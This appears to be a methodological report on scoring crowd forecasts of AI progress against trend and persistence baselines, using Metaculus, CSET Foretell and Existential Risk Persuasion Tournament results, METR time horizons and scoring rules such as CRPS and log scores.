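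The choice can matter much more on real data. METR (2026) gives three doubling times for the time horizon on its revised tasks: 196 days using all models since 2019, 131 days using those since 2023, and 89 days using those since 2024. (The first uses older estimates for the earliest models.) Extending each trend for a year from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes gives about 19, 37 and 93 hours. A crowd that predicted 50 hours would be forecasting a speed-up relative to the first two trends and a slowdown relative to the third.

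A backtest that stops at the information cutoff can help choose a window. Epoch AI's version fits each curve to the earliest data, predicts everything after that, adds one observation and repeats. The backtest should measure errors at the same horizon as the question, because the window that works best for three months ahead may work poorly for three years.

With so few observations, however, a single model can decide how the curves rank. Epoch AI checked for this by leaving out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data in its daily series, and seeing whether a different curve came out best. On any one measure, several of the accelerating curves did about as well as the best one. When two windows perform about equally well in a backtest, using both is better than choosing one.

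### Which scores to include

The baseline should extrapolate the same kind of score that will be used to resolve the question. For a question about the record score, it should extrapolate from past records rather than from the average score of all new models.

Deciding whose scores to trust is harder. On *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, a prediction-market question about a set of very hard mathematics problems, traders disagreed about whether to count a 32% score OpenAI had reported for its own model. One saw no reason to take companies' internal numbers seriously. Another thought the score clearly counted, but expected AI Digest, which ran a related forecasting contest, to make the final decision. The baseline starts at 32% if that score counts. If only independent tests count, it has to start from the best independent score, and all the earlier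 points in the series must be independent scores too. Otherwise a switch from independent to company scores will look like progress.

Most collections of benchmark scores already mix results from different sources. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 4,605 scores to measure how fast the price of a given level of AI capability was falling. Developers had reported 26% of the scores, Epoch AI 23% and other leaderboards 34%, and the rest had no clear origin. The developers' share was 40% on the ten benchmarks that Zhu used to link older models to newer ones.

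Six of those ten showed signs of contamination, meaning that test material may have leaked into training data. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of the models (the rank correlation was 0.998), but under two of Zhu's three statistical treatments it roughly halved the effect of rising capability on the price index. Under the third, the change was too uncertain to judge. This matters for a trend baseline because its slope depends on how far apart the models are, so two sources that rank models almost identically can still imply very different rates of progress.

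Even one evaluator's estimates can depend heavily on which tasks it includes. METR estimated a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, but the estimate falls to 7 hours 11 minutes if only the private tasks count. Most other models' estimates changed by 5–10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that a handful of tasks had a large effect. Someone who built a persistence baseline from the private tasks alone would start 40% lower without having made a mistake.

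dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew one METR graph of Anthropic's models several times, once with only the public models, once with only the Opus models and once with no trend lines at all. A jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fitted the data quite well. Each version would make a different baseline, and the differences would be hard to spot in a paper that printed only one of them.

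### When the measuring instrument changes

A trend baseline assumes that the early and late values were measured in the same way. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) checked this for 62 AI systems, using public evidence up to August 12, 2026. He had planned to forecast capability milestones, but found that the records didn't support the analysis.

One problem was that Costa found both a training compute estimate and a METR time horizon for only seven systems. Any baseline that predicted time horizons from compute would therefore have to be fitted to those seven. Overall, 43 systems had a compute estimate and 26 had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, whose developers keep the model weights private, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon.

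Developers have become more secretive about compute, and figures are often missing for the newest closed systems, which matter most for forecasting the frontier. A compute trend fitted to the remaining systems partly reflects which companies still publish their figures. Release dates are a safer basis for a capability baseline because they are nearly always public. A baseline for questions about compute itself can't avoid the missing data, so it needs a wider interval than its past errors suggest.

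Costa's other main problem was METR's change from Time Horizon 1.0 to version 1.1 in January 2026. He compared seven systems measured on both versions, using a logarithmic scale, and found a slope of 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). On that estimate, a doubling on the old version becomes a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. If the new version had raised or lowered every time horizon by the same percentage, the slope would have been 1 and growth rates would not have changed.

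Joining the two versions end to end can distort a trend. Going from GPT-4's old figure of 5.4 minutes to GPT-5's new figure of 214 gives 40-fold growth, compared with 26-fold in the old version and 61-fold in the new one. The revision shortened the doubling time since 2023, but METR found that it left the doubling time since 2019 unchanged. It would therefore have changed a baseline fitted to recent data but barely affected a long-run one.

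Costa cautions that seven out of 62 is not an estimate for the whole industry, because he chose the 62 systems for his own analysis and they are not a complete list of releases. Companies may have much fuller records in private. He also notes that the regression treats the old time horizons as exact and that seven systems are too few for a precise estimate. Reliably detecting a 10% change in the slope would take about 31 systems. The evidence that version 1.1 stretched the scale is fairly good, but 1.206 is too rough to use as a conversion factor.

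Switching to a new benchmark is riskier than revising an old one. Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with more answer options. The slope was close to 1 on the logit scale, 1.3 on raw percentages and almost 2 on a logarithmic scale. A forecast that applies the old benchmark's rate of progress to its successor therefore depends on the scale used. The logit result suggests that the rate carries over on that scale, but six systems are too few to establish this.

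The longest time horizons are also the least certain, and forecasts start from them. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. It put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. The drift formula treats the latest value as exact, so a baseline that uses the formula will be overconfident, particularly over short periods.

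Some errors cancel out when they affect both the starting value and the outcome. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks would raise models' time horizons by 28–47%, but leaving this correction out of both values would hardly affect the comparison. If METR adopts the correction between the two measurements, the outcome will jump for a reason that neither the crowd forecast nor the trend extrapolation was meant to predict. METR did change its tasks again in November 2026, as Kinniment and colleagues describe, so a question written that summer needs to specify which version counts.

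Using several baselines doesn't solve this problem if they share a source. In Costa's data, 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon work. Any error in METR's tasks would affect every trend line fitted to those results, so beating three such lines would be closer to passing one test than three.

### Benchmarks with only one or two scores

People often ask for forecasts soon after a benchmark comes out, when it has almost no history. A slope takes at least two scores, and two scores aren't enough to estimate how much the slope varies from year to year. The expected squared error in the drift formula isn't finite until there are four past changes.

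When a new benchmark lacks a history, the alternative is to use a reference class, a group of earlier benchmarks whose progress after release can be used instead. The table applies the yearly rise of three earlier benchmarks to a hypothetical new one whose best score so far is 10%. The three are GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test; OSWorld, a test of desktop computer tasks; and LAMBADA, which asks a model for the last word of a passage. The calculation uses logits, and for GPQA Diamond it first removes the 25% that guessing would earn.

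| Earlier benchmark | How its score rose | Rise in logits per year | Forecast for the new benchmark after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 39% to 94% in about 30 months | 1.6 | 35% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% to 72.6% in about a year | 2.1 | 48% |
| LAMBADA | 7.3% to 49% within a year | 2.5 | 58% |

All three forecasts are far above the persistence forecast of 10%. A crowd that predicted 20% would therefore beat persistence if there were almost any growth, but its forecast would still be very cautious compared with the reference class.

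But people remember these benchmarks because models did well on them. In 2021, the record on MATH was 6.9%. Progress at the rate seen on LAMBADA would have raised it to 47% within a year, close to the actual 50.3%. However, the person who suggested LAMBADA as a guide did so while discussing the 50.3% result. A list of benchmarks drawn up before that result would have included some on which progress was slow, and its typical forecast would probably have been lower.

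A fair reference class needs a rule for membership, such as including every language benchmark released in the previous five years that has at least three dated records, even if models hardly improved on it. Only progress made before the information cutoff counts. The baseline then treats each benchmark's rise as an equally likely outcome, so twenty benchmarks give a usable distribution, while three give little more than a range.

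The best recent survey of old benchmarks provides only part of this. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language benchmarks and called a benchmark saturated when its top five models scored too close together to tell apart. By that standard, 29 were saturated, including 43% of those less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, though the difference was not statistically significant. Many benchmarks evidently lose their usefulness within two years while others last much longer, so the distribution for how long a new one will stay useful should be wide.

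These percentages come from a single snapshot, so they can't show how fast the rise was. The study would also count a benchmark as saturated if the top five models bunched together at a low score, even though most of the benchmark remained unsolved. Most of the 60 benchmarks had to appear in at least five developers' reports to qualify, which leaves out those that companies ignored. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that future work follow leaderboards over time.

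Their results help with choosing similar benchmarks. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age, as were benchmarks with more questions. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the benchmarks had private questions. Earlier expert-written exams are therefore probably a better guide for a large expert-written exam than tests chosen for their fame.

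Once several models have been tested on the new benchmark, forecasters can also use the index that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks. The index estimates difficulty poorly for very new benchmarks, so the reference class is probably the better choice in the first few months.

### A protocol for the comparison

Costa asks forecasters to specify the benchmark version, the data and a frozen backtest in advance. Similar steps would address most of the problems above, and they take an afternoon for a typical benchmark question.

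1. Set the information cutoff at the moment of the crowd forecast being scored. Save the question page and the data as published that day, including the benchmark version. For an old question, use archived copies, and leave out any score or correction published later.

2. Write down two or three rules before looking at the outcome, and name one as the main baseline. For a benchmark with a history, these could be persistence, the full-history trend and the trend over the last two years. For a new one, they could be persistence and a reference class with a fixed list of members.

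3. Give each rule a full distribution, with a width based on how far it has missed at the same horizon before. Then apply whatever range and cap the platform imposed on the crowd.

4. Settle both forecasts by the same criteria, with the same eligible models, benchmark version and deadline. Small details can decide the result: the 50.3% score on MATH came out on the very day the 2022 question resolved, and a day later a persistence forecast of 6.9% would have been almost exactly right. If a ruling or a new version changes what counts, recalculate the starting values for both sides or drop the question for both.

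5. Report how the crowd did against every rule on every question, with the main baseline first.

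## How should a crowd and a baseline be scored against each other?

After a question resolves, the simplest way to score the two forecasts is by absolute error, the distance between each forecast's median and the outcome. Absolute error suits a crowd's median because, as *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains, forecasters minimize their expected absolute error by reporting the median of their beliefs. Squared error rewards them for reporting the mean, which can be much higher than the median for a quantity like revenue, where a few possible outcomes are very large.

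The scale matters too. Suppose a company's AI revenue comes to $20 billion, the crowd had predicted $10 billion and the trend baseline $40 billion. In dollars, the crowd's error is half the baseline's. But each forecast was wrong by a factor of two, so on a log scale they tie. For a quantity that grows by a percentage each year the tie is the fairer result, since errors in dollars favour whichever forecast is lower. The error to use is therefore

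|g(forecast) − g(outcome)|

where g is the logarithm for compute, revenue and prices, and the logit for percentage scores. Taking logs or logits doesn't change which forecast is the median, so a published crowd median can be converted directly. The logit does make small misses near the ceiling expensive. Predicting 97% when the result is 99% costs about as much as predicting 50% when the result is 75%.

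### Scoring the whole distribution

A median doesn't show how sure the crowd was. Two common scores use the full distribution, and both are "proper", which means forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) gives the general theory.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses F(x), the probability that the forecast gives to a result of x or less. If the outcome is y,

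CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The term 1{x ≥ y} is 0 when x is below the outcome and 1 when x is at or above it. Each value of x corresponds to a yes-or-no question, "Will the result be x or less?", and the CRPS adds up the forecast's squared errors on all of these questions. A lower score is better, and the score is in the same units as the quantity being forecast.

The logarithmic score uses only p(y), the probability density that the forecast put on the actual outcome:

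log penalty = −ln p(y)

Metaculus leaves out the minus sign, so on its site higher is better.

In the invented example below, a benchmark record ends up at 70%. The crowd forecast and the trend baseline are both normal distributions, and the errors are in raw percentage points to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Forecast | Median | Standard deviation | Absolute error | CRPS | Log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
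| Crowd | 64 | 2 | 6 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Trend baseline | 60 | 10 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Trend baseline as a single number | 60 | 0 | 10 | 10 | infinite |

The crowd's forecast was closer to the outcome and has the better CRPS. But the crowd was far too confident, because the outcome was three of its standard deviations away. The trend baseline put about 11 times as much density on the outcome of 70%, so it has the better log score.

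The ranking flips because the log score penalizes a large miss more heavily than the CRPS does. With a normal forecast, the CRPS grows roughly in proportion to the miss, while the log penalty grows with the square of the miss (Gneiting, 2004, *Assessing Probabilistic Forecasts of Continuous Weather Variables*). If the crowd had missed by 12 points instead of 6, its CRPS would have risen from 4.9 to 10.9 and its log penalty from 6.1 to 19.6.

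Besides the community median, Metaculus had a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the result toward the extremes. On the 88 numeric and date questions about AI in Metaculus' 2023 review, the Metaculus Prediction had a CRPS of 0.103 and the community median had 0.096 (lower is better). One of the analysts called these roughly on par. The community median also did better on the log score. In a comment on the review, Metaculus' analyst attributed this mainly to overconfidence, saying that the community had been too sure on the questions it got most wrong and that extremising made this worse.

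The choice of score depends partly on how people will use the forecast. Someone preparing for a 5% chance of very fast progress needs the tails to be right, and the log score penalizes errors there much more heavily. Metaculus gives this as its reason for using log scores. But with log scores, one or two bad misses can decide the whole comparison. Metaculus limits this effect by adding a small uniform density to every distribution, so that no outcome gets a density near zero. A trend baseline scored on the same questions needs the same adjustment.

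The CRPS is probably the better main measure for comparing a crowd with a trend, because the tails of both forecasts are somewhat artificial. The crowd's tails depend on the site's software, and the baseline's depend on a formula fitted to a handful of past changes. The log score is also worth reporting, because a crowd that wins on the CRPS but loses on the log score was probably close but overconfident.

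### A baseline that is only a number

The bottom row of the table shows a problem that is easy to miss. The same trend forecast has a CRPS of 6.0 with a spread and 10 without one. A second formula for the CRPS shows why:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast, and E means the average over such draws. The CRPS is the average distance between a draw and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two draws. If the forecast is a single number, the distance between draws is zero, so the CRPS equals the absolute error.

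If a normal forecast has the right width, its CRPS averages 0.56 standard deviations, while the absolute error of its median averages 0.80. A crowd whose median was only as accurate as the baseline's would therefore seem 29% more accurate if the crowd gave a distribution and the baseline gave a single number.

In Gneiting's wind-speed forecasts for a site on the Oregon–Washington border in November 2003, persistence missed by 1.51 metres per second on average and a standard time-series model by 1.53. The model's CRPS was 1.10. Comparing that with persistence's 1.51 would make the model look 27% better, even though its average error was slightly larger. Gneiting avoided this mistake by not reporting a CRPS for persistence.

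If a baseline has too few past errors to give it a spread, the comparison should use medians and absolute error for both sides.

### Averaging over questions in different units

A skill score expresses the result relative to the baseline:

skill = 1 − (crowd error / baseline error)

A skill score of 0 means the crowd matched the baseline, 1 means its forecast was perfect, and a negative value means it did worse than the baseline. On the OSWorld question from the 2025 survey, the crowd's skill against persistence was 0.74. On the question about public concern, it was between −4 and −7.

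Those two figures show why averaging skill scores across questions is a mistake. Skill can't go above 1 but has no lower limit, so a single question on which the baseline happened to be almost exactly right can outweigh dozens of good forecasts. A better method is to average the crowd's errors, average the baseline's errors, and calculate one skill score from the two averages.

That requires errors in comparable units, and a point on a benchmark isn't comparable with a billion dollars. Logs and logits help, but a series that usually moves a lot will still dominate one that hardly moves. The mean absolute scaled error deals with this by dividing each error by the average size of the past changes in the same series:

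scaled error = |forecast − outcome| / average past |change|

Each forecaster's score is the mean of its scaled errors over all the questions. In the invented compute series used earlier to build a trend, the exponent rose by an average of 0.575 a year. If the next value were 27.0, a crowd forecast of 26.7 would be off by 0.3, a scaled error of 0.3 / 0.575 = 0.52. The trend forecast of 26.88 would have a scaled error of 0.22, and the persistence forecast of 26.3 would have one of 1.22.

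The past changes should cover the same length of time as the forecast. Dividing a three-year error by a typical one-year change makes long-range questions count for more than short ones. The method also fails when a record has never moved, because the divisor is zero. (CSET's standardised trend departure, which divides by the width of a projection's interval, is a relative of this measure.)

Log scores need no rescaling. The difference between two forecasts' log scores depends only on the ratio of the probability densities they assign to the outcome, and that ratio is the same whether the outcome is measured in dollars, millions of dollars or log dollars.

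An average score describes only the questions that went into it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that platforms tend to ask questions that competitive forecasters find interesting. For AI, those may well be questions where people doubt that the trend will hold, and a crowd's skill on those questions could differ from its skill on a random sample of AI statistics.

### Comparing the two on the same questions

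Some questions are hard for everyone. If a surprise release doubles a record score, the crowd and the trend will probably both miss badly. Pairing removes most of this shared difficulty by taking the difference between the two errors on each question and then averaging the differences. Here are five invented questions:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's scaled error | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.14 |
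| Crowd's scaled error | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

The crowd's average lead is 0.14. If we treat the two rows as unrelated samples, the standard error of that lead is 0.45, so it looks like noise. The paired differences have a standard error of only 0.02, because the crowd was a little better every time. We also can't compare a crowd's average over one set of questions with a baseline's average over another, since one set may be easier.

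Metaculus uses paired scores to compare people with AI systems. In spring 2026 it put a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of ten AI bots on 99 shared questions. The score for each question was 100 times the natural log of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability. The bots averaged −1.25, which means they put about 1% less probability on the actual outcomes than the professionals did. The 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the gap could easily be luck.

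Metaculus reports that the professionals scored better than the bots on 64% of the questions. That would be quite unlikely if each team had an even chance on every question. The average was still close to even because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. A crowd could likewise beat a trend by a little on most questions and lose by a lot on the few that matter most, so a comparison should give both the average difference and the number of wins.

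A comparison based on only a few questions can mislead. When Metaculus tried ranking its users by average score, those at the top had forecast on fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. It now adds zeros to any record shorter than 40 questions to bring it up to 40.

Questions that depend on the same events provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions. One strong model can set new records on twenty benchmarks in a week, and a crowd that underestimated it will be too low on all of them. If the differences between the crowd's and the baseline's scores on those twenty questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as two independent questions. Metaculus gives related questions less weight in some tournaments.

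Weather researchers face the same difficulty, because one hour's forecast error resembles the next. They can use the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether an average score difference is distinguishable from zero and can allow for correlated errors. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) uses it to compare AI weather models with a conventional one. Gneiting used a cruder method, counting the months in which his new model had a lower error than the standard one. It did in all seven, which would have a 1 in 128 chance of happening if the two models were equally good. The equivalent for AI forecasts would be to group together all the questions that one major release affected.

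### What Metaculus's 0.44 measures

In Metaculus's 2023 review, the community's CRPS was 0.096 and the flat baseline's was 0.172, which gives a skill score of 1 − 0.096/0.172, or 0.44. To test whether luck could explain the gap, the analysts repeatedly resampled the questions. The community did as badly as the baseline in fewer than one in a thousand resamples.

The crowd's skill could be very different when measured against a trend. If a trend baseline had scored a hypothetical 0.08 on the same questions, the same crowd forecasts would have a skill of 1 − 0.096/0.08, or −0.20. If the trend had scored 0.12, the crowd's skill would be 0.20. A trend could score 0.08 without being very precise. Metaculus rescaled every question's range to run from 0 to 1, and on that scale a well-calibrated normal forecast averages 0.08 if its standard deviation is 14% of the range. The published averages aren't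 enough to tell which of the two trend scores is closer to the truth.

The width of the range, which the question writer chooses, also matters. For an outcome at position y in a range from 0 to 1, the flat baseline's CRPS is 1/3 − y(1 − y), which is 0.083 if the outcome lands in the middle and 0.333 at either end. Suppose revenue turns out to be $50 billion and the crowd, which put almost none of its probability above $100 billion, has a CRPS of $6 billion.

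| Range on the question page | Flat baseline's CRPS | Crowd's skill |
|---|---|---|
| $0–100 billion | $8.3 billion | 0.28 |
| $0–200 billion | $29.2 billion | 0.79 |
| $0–400 billion | $89.6 billion | 0.93 |

The forecast and the outcome are the same in every row. A cautious question writer who sets the upper limit well above the likely answer makes the crowd look excellent. Setting a tight range around that answer builds some of the writer's own knowledge into the flat baseline. On the real questions, outcomes seem to have been spread widely across the ranges. If they had been spread evenly, the flat baseline would have averaged 0.167, very close to the 0.172 that Metaculus found.

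The crowd also had an advantage because it could update its forecast on news until the question closed, while the flat distribution was fixed. Metaculus averaged each score over the life of the question, so a forecast that stood for two months counted twice as much as one that stood for a month. Some of the 0.44 must come from the crowd's updating.

Metaculus has reasonable grounds for comparing its forecasts with a flat distribution. Critics had called its AI forecasts "near chance", and a flat distribution is a sensible version of chance. For its everyday scores, Metaculus describes the flat prior as impartial and acknowledges that it is "pretty easy to beat". It wanted a score that users could reliably raise with time, effort and skill, including newcomers whom negative numbers would discourage.

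A flat distribution also works on every question, while a trend needs past data to extrapolate. One of the review's own examples asks when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced, and there are no earlier dates to extrapolate from. Many AI questions are like this, and leaving them out would have shrunk an already small sample of 88. It is better to report two results, one using the flat baseline for all the questions and one using a trend for those with a past series, such as hardware and benchmark questions.

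Metaculus's more recent figures don't compare the crowd with trend extrapolation either, because its Baseline score still uses a flat distribution. The average score on continuous questions was +13 as of November 2023. The worst possible score, −230, is 50 times the natural log of 0.01, the lowest density the site allows. On that scale, +13 corresponds to putting about 1.3 times as much density on the outcome as a flat forecast.

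The 2026 results use other baselines, none of which is a trend. Metaculus gives the Community Prediction an average Peer score of 14.8, which measures it against the site's other forecasters, and notes that it has ranked in the top ten over every two-year period since 2016. A separate leaderboard sets zero at the performance of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a choice Metaculus calls arbitrary. The two highest entries in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*, at 36.00 and 22.38, appear to be the professionals and the community. The best AI model listed, Claude Opus 4.5, has 19.54. All these scores cover every topic on the site, not just AI.

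## What did studies that ran a crowd and a baseline side by side find?

Two organisations have scored a crowd and a fixed rule on the same questions, with different results. On CSET's Foretell platform, the crowd beat a projection from past data. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, and their combined forecast showed no sign of beating trend extrapolation. Both tests included questions on subjects other than AI.

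### Foretell's crowd against a projection

CSET analysed the 16 Foretell questions about metrics that had resolved by March 23, 2021, the date of the post on the CSET Foretell blog. The baseline was exponential smoothing, a trend method that gives recent values more weight than old ones. It keeps a running estimate of the series' level, ℓ, and of its slope, b, and updates both with each new value y:

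ℓ(t) = αy(t) + (1 − α)(ℓ(t−1) + b(t−1))

b(t) = β(ℓ(t) − ℓ(t−1)) + (1 − β)b(t−1)

The forecast for τ periods ahead is ℓ + τb. CSET's version can also add a seasonal pattern. The weights α and β lie between 0 and 1. If α is 1, the level is the latest value. If α is smaller, the level reflects only part of any sudden change, so after a sharp fall the projection can start well above the latest value.

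As with its trend departures, CSET divided every error by W, the width of the projection's 95% interval. With T for the projection, C for the crowd's mean forecast and Y for the outcome, the errors are

projection error = |Y − T| / W

crowd error = |Y − C| / W

The projection for trade between the United States and China in 2020 was $635 billion, with an interval $151 billion wide. The crowd's mean forecast was $510 billion, and the outcome was $560 billion. The projection missed by $75 billion, or 0.5 of the interval's width, and the crowd missed by $50 billion, or 0.3 of the width. The crowd correctly expected trade to fall short of the projection, but it expected a shortfall of $125 billion when the actual shortfall was $75 billion.

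Dividing by W doesn't favour either side on a single question, but it affects how much each question counts in the average. A series that has been steady has a narrow interval, so if it suddenly breaks, any forecast that missed the break gets a very large scaled error.

Across the 16 metrics, CSET reports a mean error of 0.34 for the crowd and 0.56 for the projection (0.55 elsewhere in the same post). That gives the crowd a skill score of about 0.39. CSET counted differences in error of less than 0.1 as ties, and the crowd won on eight metrics, lost on three and tied on five.

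A copy of the post in the platform's archive has different figures, with mean errors of 0.28 and 0.54 and a record of nine wins, two losses and five ties. The difference probably comes from one question about Pentagon spending on AI research contracts. Spending came in below the projection in the version on CSET's own site, but above it in the archived copy, as the crowd had expected.

Moving that one outcome from about 0.6 below the projection to 0.4 above it would lower the crowd's mean error by 0.06 and the projection's by 0.01. It would also turn the crowd's loss on that question into a win, which accounts for the remaining difference. The archived question page, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research contracts* (2020), gives a resolution date of April 26, 2021, almost five weeks after the post, so the archived figures are probably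 the corrected ones.

CSET describes the crowd's lead as significant but reports no significance test. The archived copy lists the errors for each metric, which allows a rough test. The average lead is about 0.27 with a standard error of 0.11, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.51. The count of wins is weaker evidence. If the crowd and the projection were equally good, a split at least as uneven as nine to two would happen about 7% of the time, and one at least as uneven as eight to three about 23%. Both calculations assume that the 16 questions are independent, but many of them covered 2020, when the pandemic affected several of these series at once.

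### Where the crowd's lead came from

About two-thirds of the lead comes from three metrics: the share of software engineering jobs that allowed remote work, the share of O-1 visas (for people with extraordinary ability) that went to Chinese nationals, and news articles about privacy and security. On remote jobs, the projection missed by 1.6 interval widths and the crowd by 0.1. People forecasting in the second half of 2020 knew that offices had closed, but the projection could reflect this only to the extent that it already showed up in past values. Without these three metrics, the crowd still leads, with a mean error of 0.25 compared with the projection's 0.35.

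The projection was also far less accurate than it should have been if its intervals were right. At least five of the 16 outcomes fell outside its 95% intervals, when about one would be expected. For a normal distribution, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide and the average absolute error is 0.80 standard deviations, so a projection with accurate intervals would have a mean error of 0.80/3.92, or 0.20, in CSET's units. That is lower than the crowd's 0.28. Either the projection had an exceptionally bad year or its intervals were too narrow from the start.

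A crowd should do well in a year when trends break. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists as the main limitation of trend extrapolation that it assumes continuity and so can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. The pandemic was a similar break, and Foretell's crowd already knew about it when making its forecasts.

CSET didn't test persistence, which forecasts that the last value will repeat. Persistence would have been almost exactly right on CSET's main example, trade between the United States and China, which was $560 billion in both 2019 and 2020, according to Page and colleagues. The crowd missed by $50 billion and the projection by $75 billion. The projection used exponential smoothing, which treated much of the 15% fall in 2019 as temporary.

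Page and colleagues were interested only in big changes, so they argued that technical choices such as the projection algorithm shouldn't matter much. That is reasonable for a system meant to warn policymakers of unusual changes, but less so for judging whether a crowd is worth consulting, because on trade the choice of baseline determines whether the crowd won.

Even so, the crowd's departures from the projection were informative. On the 12 metrics where the forecast and the outcome both differed from the projection by enough to show up after rounding, the crowd got the direction right ten times. Its departures were also about the right size. The single multiplier that best fits them to the outcomes (by least squares) is 1.07, where 1 would leave the forecasts unchanged. This agrees with CSET's impression that the crowd gave the projection neither too much weight nor too little. Remote jobs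 strongly influence that estimate, but leaving them out only raises it to 1.2.

### The metrics about AI

Eight of the 16 metrics concern AI in some way. CSET doesn't report a separate result for them, but it can be calculated from the archived figures. In the table, a minus sign means below the projection.

| Metric | Actual departure | Crowd's forecast departure | Projection error | Crowd error |
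|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of AI publications to job postings | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Negative news about facial recognition | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Investment in facial recognition firms | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total AI publications | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Pentagon AI contracts | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Pentagon AI grants | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Jobs requiring machine-learning skills | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
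| Share of papers about computer vision | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Mean | | | 0.39 | 0.26 |

(CSET prints 0.5 as the projection error for the ratio in the top row. That looks like a slip, since the departure is −0.9 and the overall mean of 0.54 only works with 0.9.)

The crowd's skill on these eight metrics is about 0.32, compared with 0.61 on the other eight. The crowd beat the projection on four metrics, lost on one and tied on three. Its average lead is 0.13 with a standard error of 0.09, so the lead could be luck. Half of it comes from the ratio of publications to job postings, which overlaps with two other rows of the table. Without that ratio, the means are 0.24 for the crowd and 0.31 for the projection.

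CSET highlighted the crowd's misses on facial recognition. Forecasters expected funding and negative coverage to stay close to their past trends, but both fell. The projection had almost the same error, so the two questions count as ties. In its original post, CSET also listed Pentagon contracts and grants among the biggest misses, because the crowd had expected both to exceed the projection. In the archived copy, only the grants fell short, and the crowd's forecast for grants again matched the projection.

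The crowd did clearly worse than the trend projection on only one AI question, the share of papers about computer vision. It expected the share to fall, but the trend continued. Its only other loss was on funding for private technology companies, where its forecast was higher than the projection and the actual amount was lower.

The eight metrics count papers, jobs, articles and dollars. None measures what AI systems can do, and most change more slowly than record benchmark scores. The Foretell test is therefore better evidence about forecasts of AI spending and research activity than about forecasts of AI capabilities.

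### Forecasts made partway through the year

CSET cautions that the sample was small, the questions covered periods of different lengths, and some questions stayed open during the period they covered. The crowd could therefore have had data that the projection didn't have.

The Pentagon contracts question shows how much the forecasting window could overlap with the period being forecast. It covered spending from July 1 to December 31, 2020, but forecasting opened on August 3 and closed on December 7, when about 87% of the period had passed. The crowd's advantage on this question was probably modest, because spending data come out slowly and most people didn't return to update (the RAND Forecasting Initiative archive lists 109 forecasts from 83 people). But the US government publishes trade figures every month, so someone forecasting trade near the end of 2020 could have added up most of the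 year.

For the questions where this risk seemed greatest, CSET recalculated the crowd forecast as of an earlier date, before some or all of the relevant data came out. It found no material difference in any case it checked. It also planned to close future questions before the period they covered began.

On trade, however, an earlier forecast gives a different result. In October 2020, Page and colleagues reported a crowd forecast of $491 billion for that year, compared with a projection of $622 billion. The actual figure was $560 billion, so the crowd would have missed by $69 billion and the projection by $62 billion, which is a tie under CSET's rule. By the time of the test, the crowd's forecast had risen to $510 billion and the projection to $635 billion, so the crowd missed by $50 billion and the projection by $75 billion.

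### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament involved much longer waits. It brought together 169 people, about half superforecasters and half experts, to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone and then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, payable after those dates. On some questions it also rewarded people for predicting their peers' forecasts.

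Participants also had to write arguments that would help others forecast better. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that they stopped updating on October 31, 2022, so they couldn't use news from the following two years. Questions about 2024 therefore don't have the overlap that complicates the Foretell test.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. That September, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which compared the forecasts with two rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat either rule, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

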